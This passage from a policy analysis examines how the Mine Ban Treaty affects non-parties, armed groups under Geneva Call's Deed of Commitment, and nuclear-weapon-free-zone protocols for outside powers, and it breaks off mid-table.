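The treaty has no inspectorate. The main check on states outside it is *Landmine Monitor*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for promoting the ban. The campaign has an interest in showing that the ban works, but it documents its findings in detail. Its researchers found tenders for mine parts in an Indian government procurement database. Each year they also ask South Korea's defense ministry whether any company has made mines. The ministry used to answer no, but in 2025 it did not reply. A South Korean company had displayed a new artillery-delivered mine at an arms fair the previous October.

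Fewer governments now lay mines than when the treaty began. Around 2000, *Landmine Monitor* reported new use by more than a dozen governments, and by 2007 it found only two, Myanmar and Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the latest edition reports use by four states outside the treaty: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia.

Production also fell, mostly because producers joined the treaty. In 2025, 36 of its members were former producers of antipersonnel mines. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States had also stopped production without joining. Twelve other states were listed as still making mines or not having promised to stop, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines thought that only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively producing them. Singapore's one known producer left the business by 2015, but the country remains on the list because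 its government wants to keep the right to make mines. In 2026 the list grew to 15 states, including five active producers, one of which was Poland.

Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a "virtual end" to transfers of mines between states. At least nine states outside the treaty have declared export moratoria: China, India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most did so before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have caused those moratoria. It probably made them easier to keep, because its members may not buy mines, which left exporters with few customers. Mines are also so cheap that the lost sales were worth little. Iran may be an exception to the end of transfers, since it advertised antipersonnel mines for export in 2024 or 2025.

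The evidence on stockpiles is weaker. *Landmine Monitor* once estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines and now puts the figure below 50 million. However, the old total included a guess of 110 million for China, which later said it had fewer than 5 million. Most of the apparent fall may therefore come from correcting that guess. The record for states in the treaty is much firmer, since 94 of them have reported destroying a total of more than 55 million mines.

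These counts cover governments, but armed groups also lay mines, and some of them have made their own pledges. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2024. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of these casualties, and improvised mines caused 2,077.

States can also show support for the treaty without joining it. Each year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution that urges all states to join. The resolution passed by 142 votes to none with 18 abstentions in 1997, and by 173 to 1 with 14 abstentions in 2024. The treaty had 164 parties at the time of the 2024 vote, so at least nine states outside the treaty voted for the resolution. Singapore was one of them, although it said a blanket ban might be counterproductive. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea said they shared the treaty's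 humanitarian aims but that their security needs kept them from joining.

A few states outside the treaty also file the annual reports on stocks and minefields that it requires of its parties. Morocco has done so regularly, and Poland did for years before it ratified in 2012. Laos last filed one in 2011 and announced in November 2024 that it would submit another.

A government can vote for UN resolutions supporting the mine ban treaty and still use mines. Burma News International's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* reports that Myanmar has voted for recent resolutions, though its army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began. But more than a dozen states, including Finland, Oman and Sri Lanka, joined the treaty after voting for several resolutions in a row, and for them the votes seem to have been a step toward membership.

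### American policy from 1992 to 2026

The United States came close to the treaty's rules several times and then moved away again.

| Year | President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Moratorium on exports, passed by Congress |
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | No plan to join; no mines without self-destruct devices after 2010; others allowed anywhere |
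| 2014 | Obama | No production or purchase; no use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Use allowed outside Korea again, if the mines self-destruct |
| 2022 | Biden | Obama's limits restored; no transfers outside Korea |
| 2024 | Biden | Two transfers to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Biden's limits reversed |

American conduct changed much less than American policy. US forces scattered about 118,000 mines, including antitank mines, in the 1991 Gulf War. Over the next three decades, the only reported American use of an antipersonnel mine was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States has made no antipersonnel mines since 1997. *Landmine Monitor* took the country off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022, although production never resumed. The United States has also been one of the largest donors to mine clearance, but a freeze on its foreign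 aid has disrupted clearance programs, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The clearest break came in November 2024, when the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. It announced a second transfer in December. The export moratorium had lasted 32 years and Biden's own 2022 policy had ruled out such transfers, but the government broke this political commitment as soon as it had a strong reason to.

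A further change may have come in 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes *Landmine Monitor* as finding visual evidence that American forces may have used antivehicle mines in Iran in March. The mines came from Gator, an air-dropped system. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but Gator normally scatters antipersonnel mines with them. It is one of the mixed systems the United States tried to protect at Oslo.

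### Influence or lack of need

Bower argues that the Mine Ban Treaty affected even the powerful states that rejected it, because they still accept the wider body of law to which it belongs. Many theories of international relations predict that a treaty will have little effect on such states. China, Russia and the United States all claim to support the humanitarian norms behind the ban. They can refuse to join, but they cannot easily dismiss the subject as irrelevant to them, so they have to justify themselves.

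Because these states have not ratified the treaty, Bower looked for its influence using the two tests that lawyers use to identify customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind states without a treaty. The first is practice, in this case whether non-parties refrain from using mines. The second is what they say about the rule, especially at important moments in the treaty's history. He concluded that the treaty had shaped the conduct and language of states that officially rejected it. He later developed the argument in a 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*.

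The second test helps separate the treaty's influence from the effect of falling military need. An army that finds mines useless can stop buying them. Its government does not need to tell the United Nations that it supports the treaty's aims, or to promise, as Clinton did, to join once the military finds a substitute. Governments that present their mines as a regrettable exception are treating the ban as the normal standard.

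The rival explanation is that states gave up only what they didn't need. Mines had lost some of their military appeal before the treaty. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. In 2002 congressional auditors reported that the US military had no evidence that its mines had hurt Iraqi forces in 1991, and that some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines that might endanger or slow down their own troops. The later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were mostly against insurgents, and fast-moving troops had little use for minefields in them. The exception in Obama's policy fits this explanation well, because it covered the one place where the military said it still needed mines.

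Wars between non-parties are a better test, because at least one side is likely to want mines. In December 2001, after an attack on India's parliament, India and Pakistan moved their armies to the border and laid mines there, with India alone laying roughly 2 million. Both had export moratoria and had spoken in favor of eventually eliminating mines, but these commitments did not prevent one of the largest mine-laying operations in decades. Both governments said they would mark and clear the minefields, as Amended Protocol II required, so that weaker agreement may have affected them more than the ban did.

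The evidence on use in war therefore favors the rival explanation. Bower wrote when few governments were laying mines, and it is hard to find a non-party that badly needed mines and did without them. His case is stronger for exports and for the American decisions of 2014 and 2022. The Obama administration had no urgent military reason to renounce production, and it announced the decision at a conference of the treaty's members. But the United States had already gone 17 years without producing mines.

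### Mines in the war over Ukraine

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Some came from Soviet stocks, but Russia made others as recently as 2021. One new type, the POM-3, has a sensor that detects footsteps. Russian forces have also dropped small plastic mines from drones onto residential areas of Kherson. Russia had abstained on the annual UN resolution for decades, but in 2024 it cast the only vote against it. Russia's stated position changed along with its conduct, as Bower's approach would suggest, but neither shows restraint.

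Ukraine is a harder case because it is a party to the treaty. Human Rights Watch found that in 2022 rockets scattered mines around Izium, a city under Russian occupation, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine said that it was complying with the treaty and investigating. In its report for 2024, Ukraine declared that it did not produce antipersonnel mines, while volunteer groups were openly raising money to 3D-print 10,000 of them. Ukraine also received American shells that winter, each carrying 36 mines.

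On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the mine ban treaty until the end of the war. Its government relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which can release a state from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that when Ukraine accepted the ban, it was relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that under Article 73 this rule does not apply in armed conflict, but that article only leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The campaign has a stronger argument that the treaty's drafters clearly expected that a party might be invaded, because the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and keeps a state at war from leaving. Several governments have objected to the suspension, according to Human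 Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025).

Ukraine had joined the treaty and Russia had not, and both used mines. Russia's use is extensive and largely undisguised, while the scale of Ukraine's was still unclear in late 2025. Ukraine also spent three years denying or investigating its forces' use of mines before it tried to change its legal position. The treaty made using mines politically difficult for Ukraine in a way that it did not for Russia, but it did not stop Ukraine from using them. This suggests that under enough military pressure, membership does not protect the ban much better than a non-party's goodwill does.

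### The five withdrawals

In 2025 five states near Ukraine became the first to withdraw from the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now has 162 parties, down from 166.

All five withdrawing states border Russia, and the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states wrote that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated". This seems to fit the need explanation, but statements from three of the countries' militaries fit it less well. Latvia's military advised against leaving in January 2024, and its commander said other weapons were far more efficient. In December 2024, almost three years into Russia's full-scale war, the commander of Estonia's forces told parliament that the country did not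 need to withdraw to defend itself. The ministers recommended withdrawal three months later. Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability, and when the prime minister announced the decision to leave, he said Finland faced no immediate military threat.

Officers may have been reluctant to contradict government policy, so their statements are imperfect evidence of military need. Still, the statements suggest that the governments wanted the freedom to choose, and perhaps to show resolve to Russia and their own voters, more than they wanted a particular weapon. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty.

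The withdrawals are also a problem for Bower's second test. All five states had voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. If using the language of legal obligation showed that a state had absorbed the rule, these states should have been among the last to leave.

Finland, which destroyed about a million mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, plans to start making a million new ones in 2028, The National reports. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million. That is more than a quarter of the number all the treaty's members have destroyed since it began, and would probably give Poland the largest stock after Russia's.

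### What American membership would have changed

If the majority had met the American demands in 1997, the United States would probably have signed. The Senate could still have rejected the treaty, as it did the nuclear test ban. But in 1999 the Senate approved Amended Protocol II, which the military supported, so it might also have approved a mine ban with exceptions.

Membership would have placed some useful limits on the United States. The 2024 transfers to Ukraine would have been illegal unless the concessions had covered them, and a new president could not have reversed the policy with a memorandum. However, the five withdrawals show that a state at peace can leave on only six months' notice. American pressure might also have brought in allies such as South Korea, though an exception for Korea would have exempted most of what mattered there.

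Concessions to bring the United States into the treaty could have increased stockpile destruction only slightly. The United States has already reduced its stock from more than 10 million mines to about 3 million without joining. If membership had led it to destroy the rest, that would have added 3 million to the 55 million that the parties have destroyed. That gain would have disappeared if the same concessions had led other members to keep 6% of the mines they destroyed. Any state could have used a broad exception for mixed systems, and a nine-year delay would have given governments time to change their minds.

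Amended Protocol II, which allows mines under conditions, is the closest thing to a test of the softer approach because the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined it. It has a little over 100 member states, far fewer than the ban. This runs against the usual expectation that milder terms bring more members, although states that had accepted a complete ban had less reason to also join a weaker agreement. The protocol has also not been effective when the great powers that joined it wanted to use mines. Russia was bound by it when Russian forces scattered mines over Kherson.

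The better argument for concessions concerns Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which have now left. A treaty that allowed self-destructing mines, or let a party suspend its duties when attacked, would have permitted much of what they now want to do. It might have kept them as members and made Ukraine's suspension lawful. In return, they might have accepted limits such as a ban on long-lasting mines, which would have helped civilians who live near the minefields after a war. But the exceptions requested in 1997 probably would not have satisfied them, because four of the five want permanent defenses along their borders with Russia or Belarus, and Poland has spoken of exporting mines to allies.

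## Armed groups that cannot sign treaties

Unlike the states that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, rebel movements and unrecognized governments cannot join it, even if they accept all its terms. UNMAS, the United Nations mine action service, notes that the treaty was opened for signature only to states. Yet armed groups are major users of mines. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) cites counts by *Landmine Monitor*, which found armed groups using antipersonnel mines in at least 28 countries between 1999 and 2009 and suspected 21 governments of using them in the same period.

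The laws of war bind these groups. Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum rules for both sides in a civil war. The Mine Ban Treaty applies to armed groups only indirectly, by requiring its members to punish anyone who uses mines on their territory. That threat does little to deter a rebel who already faces prison for rebellion. Bongard and Somer add that groups may not feel bound by rules they neither helped write nor formally accepted.

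In 2000, members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines founded Geneva Call, a Swiss nongovernmental organization, to offer armed groups a document they could sign. Bongard and Somer worked there when they wrote their article, which is still the fullest account of how the arrangement works.

### The terms of the Deed of Commitment

Geneva Call (2023) publishes a text in which an armed group promises never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and to destroy those it has. The group also promises to cooperate in clearing mines and helping victims, to give its fighters the necessary orders and to punish those who disobey. It must report on its progress and allow inspections wherever there may be mines. Geneva Call may publicize any violation.

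The Deed is stricter than the treaty in some respects. The treaty bans devices designed for a person to set off, while the Deed bans any device that a person can set off, including homemade bombs and some antivehicle mines. The treaty also lets its members keep a few mines for training, but the Deed does not allow this. Unlike the treaty, however, the Deed sets no deadline for destroying stocks.

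| Subject | Mine Ban Treaty | Deed of Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can accept it | States | Armed groups and unrecognized authorities |
| Destruction of stocks | Within four years | No deadline |
| Reports | Every year, to the United Nations | No fixed schedule, to Geneva Call |
| On-site investigation | If a majority of parties votes for it | Whenever Geneva Call decides |
| Response to a violation | Measures that the parties agree on | Publicity |

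The sixth clause provides that the Deed "shall not affect our legal status". It refers to a similar line in Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. Diplomats included that line in 1949 to reassure governments that following the rules of war would not turn rebels into a recognized power. According to Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, the Deed is legally a unilateral declaration by the group. France's statements on nuclear testing were also unilateral declarations, but the rule the International Court of Justice applied to them was a rule for states. The Canton of Geneva signs as custodian and takes on no legal obligation. A group has to accept the whole text.

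### Inspection by a private organization

Geneva Call checks compliance through the groups' own reports, information from outsiders such as journalists and mine-clearance charities, and visits by its staff. By February 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. In a typical year, 54% to 79% of the treaty's members filed their annual updates. This comparison favors the groups, because an email or a conversation could count as a report.

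The bigger difference is that a group consents to visits when it signs, so Geneva Call does not have to ask a meeting of governments for permission each time. By 2012 it had visited 29 signatories, and no signatory had refused. Of the 12 it had not visited, seven had dissolved and the other five were in countries whose governments would not let the visitors through.

In November 2006, United Nations monitors reported that Ethiopia, a party to the treaty, had sent 180 antipersonnel mines to the authorities in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia whose leaders had signed the Deed. Ethiopia and Puntland both denied it. In July 2007, Puntland let Geneva Call's team into several military camps, where the only banned mines the team found were 48 that Puntland had declared in 2004. The treaty's members, by contrast, never sent a fact-finding mission to Ethiopia.

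The inspection was still weak evidence that no transfer had taken place, because Puntland had eight months to move the mines. A British charity later destroyed the 48 mines, then another 460 antipersonnel mines. Either Puntland's declaration was incomplete or more mines had turned up since.

### Signatories and mines destroyed

By September 2017, 49 armed movements had signed the mine ban deed, and signatories had destroyed tens of thousands of stockpiled mines, according to Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017). This is Geneva Call's latest published count for mines alone. The organization has since concentrated on newer deeds about children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. Its summary of its work in 2025, *Preserving humanity on all fronts*, reports contact with 186 groups and 15 new commitments of all kinds.

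The Deed currently restrains fewer groups than have signed it. Of the 41 groups that had signed by 2012, 16 were Somali factions that signed in 2002, and 19 were no longer active. Some had joined governments, while others had dissolved or given up fighting.

The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, accounts for much of the stockpile destruction. It had destroyed 8,642 mines by November 2008, according to Geneva Call's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction* (2008), and 20,493 by the time it finished in January 2019. States in the treaty have destroyed far more. Few armed groups own large stocks, and many make mines as they need them, so the Deed matters mainly for its effect on whether groups use mines.

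### The investigation in the Philippines

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines, signed the Deed in 2000 and soon faced accusations of breaking it. Geneva Call sent a six-member mission in April 2002. The Philippine government, citing security, would not let the mission's foreign members, including the technical experts, visit the relevant sites.

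The MILF admitted to the mission that its fighters used homemade bombs that they set off by pulling a string. The MILF believed the Deed allowed these bombs because a fighter decided when they went off. The mission answered that a passer-by could also set one off by walking into the string, and the MILF agreed to stop using them.

More serious allegations came after August 2008. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a peace agreement would have given the MILF control over more than 700 areas, but the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional and fighting with the government resumed. Between then and May 2009, Geneva Call identified over 20 alleged cases of mine use by the MILF. Most of the allegations came from the government. The MILF denied some incidents and admitted others, but claimed the weapons it used were legal under the Deed. Few neutral witnesses were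 available because most civilians had fled.

Geneva Call asked both sides to approve an investigation. The MILF agreed quickly and the government eventually agreed too, but the team could not start work until 17 November 2009, after both sides had suspended military operations. Chris Rush of Geneva Call led the team, whose other members were Eric David, a professor of international law in Brussels, and Phil Halford, an explosives specialist. Over ten days they visited sites, interviewed witnesses and inspected devices that had reportedly been recovered. Representatives of both sides' ceasefire committees went with them for security, which may have made some witnesses less frank.

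The team had to determine whether anyone had used antipersonnel mines, whether it was the MILF, and, if so, whether the MILF's commanders knew or should have known. It looked at two single incidents and two series of incidents. It found that someone had used antipersonnel mines in both series and probably in one of the single incidents, but not in the other. The mines in the confirmed cases were homemade bombs that their victims set off.

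The investigators could not answer the second question, because several armed groups were active in the area and more than a year had passed since the first incidents. For one series, they found "substantial grounds" to think that MILF forces may have been involved, and they reached a similar view on the probable case, but they could not prove it. They found no evidence that the leadership had known of or condoned any use of mines. Geneva Call's president complained that the delay had damaged the evidence.

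Geneva Call recommended that the MILF add the ban to its code of conduct and teach it to its fighters, and the MILF agreed. The findings became public in March 2010. Geneva Call later presented the full report at Camp Darapanan, an MILF base, according to GMA News' *Group wishes success for peace between Aquino govt, MILF*. PA-X (2010), a database of peace agreements, records that the two sides also settled the terms of a joint mine-clearance project in May. They had first agreed to the project in 2007, so it was not mainly a result of the investigation.

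As far as the published accounts show, nobody was punished as a result of the mission. But it went further than the treaty's own procedure, under which members had not yet sent a single fact-finding mission despite credible allegations against several states. David believed it was the first such investigation that both a government and the rebels fighting it had agreed to and helped carry out.

### What groups gain and why governments object

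An armed group that signs a commitment not to use landmines gives up a cheap weapon. It may do so for humanitarian reasons or to protect its own supporters. An MILF representative told the ICRC that some commanders had seen no need to sign, but that "if we continued to use landmines, our people suffer". He also said that a 2001 agreement with the government that included a promise not to use mines had given the movement "the image of having respect for international law".

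That image helps a movement that wants a state or a place in government. Nicolas Florquin, a researcher on armed groups quoted by ReliefWeb, pointed out that signatories can claim the moral high ground and press governments outside the treaty to do the same. Konaev and Fazal, two political scientists, argue that groups are more likely to respect the laws of war if they seek international recognition and have strong military capacity.

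Some governments object for the same reason. A state fighting rebels usually wants other countries to treat them as criminals or terrorists. At Geneva Call's ceremony, rebel leaders sign a treaty-like document alongside a representative of the canton of Geneva, in the city hall room where diplomats adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Turkey objected after the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which it considers a terrorist organization, signed in 2006. Some parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have argued that nobody should approach an armed group in this way without the consent of the state concerned.

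Geneva Call replies that signing neither changes a group's legal status nor legitimizes it. The claim about legal status is convincing, because it is written into the text and no state has to treat a signatory differently. The claim about legitimacy is harder to accept, because no clause can stop a group from using its signature to look respectable, and groups often sign mainly for that reason.

The better defense is that governments can benefit too. The Philippine government allowed the 2009 mission on the grounds that it would help ensure signatories kept to the mine ban, and its soldiers had an interest in that. Burundi's ambassador attended when the country's main rebel movement signed in 2003. A government that blocks inspections also gives up a chance to prove its accusations.

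A group that breaks its promise could in principle lose its improved reputation. But Geneva Call prefers to raise violations privately and publicly exposes only the worst cases. It has never repudiated a group's Deed, though it could. This restraint keeps groups talking and lets inspectors back in, but it also means a group can sign for the reputation and break its promise at fairly low risk.

### Whether signing changes conduct

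Bongard and Somer judged in 2012 that signatories had a good record. Geneva Call had found conclusive evidence of a violation of the bans on using, making, acquiring or transferring mines in only one case, for which they refer readers to the MILF. But the Philippine mission shows how hard it is to find conclusive evidence. When a group lays mines in a war zone, investigators may find only a crater and several suspects. The finding also comes from Geneva Call itself, which recruits the signatories and needs donors to believe in the Deed.

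A fairer test would compare signatories with other groups, but the two differ from the start, because groups that have already decided to give up mines are the most likely to sign. In an invented example, 40 of 100 groups have little use for mines and 60 rely on them. In a given year, 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second lay mines, whether or not they sign. If 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second sign, 11 of the 40 signatories (about 28%) will lay mines, compared with 41 of the 60 other groups (about 68%). The Deed would look very effective even though signing had no effect on mine use.

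Geneva Call's admission rules add to this problem. It accepts a signature only if the group has a clear chain of command and Geneva Call's staff can freely enter the group's territory. These conditions are sensible because the group must be able to carry out its promise and outsiders must be able to check it, but they also exclude the groups least able or willing to comply. Bongard and Somer name Colombia's FARC and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers as probably the heaviest users of mines among armed groups, and neither country appears in their list of places with signatories. MindaNews reported that the other two signatories in the Philippines were factions that had broken away from the communist New People's Army, which had not itself signed.

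Comparing each group with its own past conduct avoids part of the problem. By 2007 Geneva Call had 34 signatories, and many had used mines before they signed, so they had something to give up. But groups often sign during a ceasefire or peace talks, when they would lay fewer mines anyway. The allegations against the MILF multiplied in 2008, when the collapse of its peace agreement put the most strain on its promise.

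*International Conventions and Nonstate Actors*, an academic study of the mine ban, uses game theory to model how governments and rebels influence each other's decisions to accept a ban and then comply with it, and tests the model against evidence on mines. Most earlier studies had looked at each side in isolation, according to the Peace Science Digest, a review of research on conflict. Modeling the decision to sign helps with the problem of selection because the study also tries to explain why groups sign. For instance, a rebel group may sign partly to put pressure on its opponent, in which case its signature is weaker evidence that it had already given up mines.

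*How to keep armed groups from using land mines*, a 2018 research summary from James Madison University, concludes that armed groups can be given incentives to accept and obey humanitarian rules, and can even lead states to do so. Sudan fits this account, since its main rebel movement signed the Deed in 2001 and the government ratified the treaty in 2003, although by then the two sides were also negotiating an end to their war.

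The Deed can be useful even if the groups that sign it were already willing, because they may still need help to do what they intend. The Polisario Front relied on a British charity's technical assistance to destroy its mines. The MILF's leaders had to persuade doubtful commanders, and a signed text gave them something to enforce. Without the 2002 mission, MILF fighters would probably have kept using string-pulled bombs, believing that the Deed allowed them.

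Selection limits how much the Deed can reduce overall mine use. *Landmine Monitor* confirmed use by armed groups in four countries in 2010–2011, the lowest number it had recorded. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 13 countries, including Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. Many of the fighters laying mines in those three countries belong to jihadist movements that reject the international order, so they do not seek international approval as other rebels do. Geneva Call's work in the Sahel in 2025 focused instead on local self-defense groups.

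## Nuclear-free zones and the nuclear ban, with and without terms for outsiders

Geneva Call wrote a separate document for armed groups, because those groups could not join the mine ban. Latin American governments had done something similar for the nuclear powers in 1967, when they agreed in the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. The United States and the Soviet Union could not join a treaty whose members give up nuclear weapons, but those members would be safer if both powers promised not to attack them. The negotiators therefore attached a protocol, a separate treaty with only the duties meant for outsiders.

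States in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia later set up their own nuclear-weapon-free zones. Each has a protocol for the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*. The central duty is a negative security assurance, a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

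In April 1995 each of the five powers declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, although all except China made an exception for a state that attacked alongside a nuclear power. For most states, a protocol therefore mainly turns an existing political commitment into a legal one. It is hard to tell whether the protocols have restrained anyone, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war anywhere since 1945.

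### Terms that all five powers accepted

*Additional Protocol II to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) has three substantive articles. A nuclear power that joins can keep its whole arsenal, but it must respect the Latin American zone, must not contribute to violations there, and must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members.

The drafters had also made the main treaty easier for the nuclear powers to accept. Early drafts counted missiles and other delivery vehicles as nuclear weapons, but the final definition leaves out any vehicle that can be separated from the explosive. The treaty forbids members to let anyone store or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory, but it does not mention ships or aircraft that pass through carrying them. The commission that prepared the treaty explained that each member could decide whether to allow such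 transit. The United States cared about this because its navy used these waters and would neither confirm nor deny what its ships carried.

The protocol does not allow reservations, so the powers attached interpretive declarations, which state how a government understands the text it is accepting. These can differ little from reservations. Under the Vienna Convention, a statement that changes a state's legal duties is a reservation whatever the state calls it.

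The American declaration, which appears in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971), recorded the commission's view of transit. The treaty defined territory partly by each member's own laws, and some Latin American states claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles, so the United States refused to recognize any claim that it thought broke international law. It also warned that it would regard an armed attack by a member with a nuclear power's help as incompatible with that member's duties, which implied that the member might lose the guarantee.

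Other parts of the declaration made the arrangement stricter. The United States insisted that the ban covered nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because they use the same technology as weapons. It also volunteered to treat overseas territories in the region the same way as the members, once the countries responsible for them accepted a companion protocol.

Declarations let governments join the same agreement while disagreeing about what it means. When the Soviet Union signed in 1978, it declared that allowing nuclear weapons to pass through the region would go against the treaty's aims, nearly the opposite of the American view. Even with terms written for them, the five powers took almost 12 years to ratify. All had done so by January 1979, according to *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* on Overheid.nl, a Dutch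 government database.

The arrangement came under some strain in 1982, when Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina and some of its ships carried nuclear depth charges. The British defense ministry admitted this in 2003 but said that Britain had not broken the treaty because those ships had stayed out of the islands' territorial waters. Argentina had not yet ratified the treaty, so the promise not to attack members did not protect it. At the time, Latin American governments could not check where the weapons were.

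In February 2026 the agency that oversees the zone, OPANAL (2026), again called on France, Russia, Britain and the United States to revise or drop their declarations, which it says contradict the "letter and spirit" of the treaty. The exceptions do make the guarantee weaker than the one in the text, but they are fairly narrow, and the American and Soviet governments probably would not have ratified without them.

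### Why nobody has signed the Bangkok protocol

Ten Southeast Asian governments signed the Bangkok Treaty in December 1995. Its nuclear-weapon-free zone covers the members' territory, continental shelves and exclusive economic zones (Centre for International Law, *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, 1995). An exclusive economic zone can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing and seabed resources there, but foreign ships may sail freely.

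In the Centre for International Law's *1995 Protocol to the Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995), a nuclear power promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any member, and separately promises not to do so anywhere within the zone. According to the United Nations' *Treaty of Bangkok*, the second promise and the coverage of economic zones both go beyond other zone treaties.

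Suppose an American submarine with nuclear missiles is 150 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. Under the first promise, it may not fire them at the Philippines. The nuclear powers think the second promise also bars it from firing them at China or Russia, because it would be using the weapons from within the zone. China and Russia could not attack the submarine with a nuclear weapon either. The protocol would therefore limit how the nuclear powers fight and deter each other, as well as how they treat Southeast Asia.

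Either term would have been much easier to accept without the other. A ban on firing from inside the zone would barely restrict submarines if the zone ended at the edge of territorial waters, 12 nautical miles out, because they rarely patrol there. If the protocol banned only attacks on members, the size of the zone would hardly matter to a submarine commander. Together, the two terms would ban firing from a large part of the South China Sea.

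The nuclear powers also complain that the boundaries of the economic zones in the South China Sea are unsettled, so they could not know where their duties applied. The United States wanted a right to be represented before the treaty's governing bodies. This is reasonable because the members can meet to decide on measures against a nuclear power that breaks the protocol, and that power has no seat. The powers' complaint about the passage of ships is weaker. The treaty preserves navigation rights under the law of the sea and lets each member decide whether to allow port visits. Members may not transport nuclear weapons, but they need not stop other states from doing so.

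The nuclear powers and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) resumed talks in 2011 and planned a signing ceremony for July 2012. France, Russia and Britain then said they would attach reservations, and ASEAN postponed the ceremony. Unlike the Latin American protocol, the Bangkok protocol has no article forbidding reservations, so the obstacle appears to be ASEAN's policy more than the protocol's text. ASEAN has some reason to be cautious, because OPANAL, the agency for the Latin American zone, has been unable to get the nuclear powers to withdraw the statements they made half a century ago. But ASEAN has so far received no legal promise because it is holding out for one without exceptions.

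### China's offer to sign alone

China first said in 1999 that it was ready to sign the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-free zone treaty. In July 2025 it told Malaysia that it would sign "without reservations" once the documents were ready, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China will sign nuclear-free zone treaty ‘without reservations’, says Tok Mat* (2025). A week earlier, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman had said only that China was willing to take the lead in signing and would stay in touch with ASEAN, as TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone* reports. Malaysian state media said that Russia had also agreed to sign and that the United States was still reviewing the matter.

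ASEAN has been considering whether to let the nuclear powers sign one at a time. Hamzah (2025), in *ASEAN Welcomes Any Individual Nuclear Weapon States To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty*, reports that each would have to sign without reservations and give written assurance of this beforehand. None had signed by April 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*. GMA News' *Southeast Asia to remain a nuclear weapon-free zone* (2026) reports that in May ASEAN's leaders again welcomed any power willing to sign without reservations and asked their experts to narrow the differences with the remaining powers.

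China appears to give up little by making the promise, because it has said since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. By signing alone, it would also draw attention to the American refusal. But China's missile submarines are based on Hainan island and are thought to patrol the South China Sea. If those waters belong to the economic zones of Vietnam or the Philippines, China would be promising not to fire from its own patrol area. China claims most of the sea for itself, so it could sign without reservations and still say that the protocol does not apply there. The protocol would then have the same problem as China's missile pledges, which China and the United States interpret differently.

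### Drafting, region and period

Latin America and Southeast Asia differ in more than their treaties. In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and after the Cuban missile crisis neither planned to base any in Latin America. Comparing the other zones helps separate the effects of these political circumstances from the effects of how the treaties were written. The dates come from the United Nations.

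| Zone treaty | Nuclear powers that have signed the main protocol | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco, Latin America (1967) | All five, 1967–1978 | All five |
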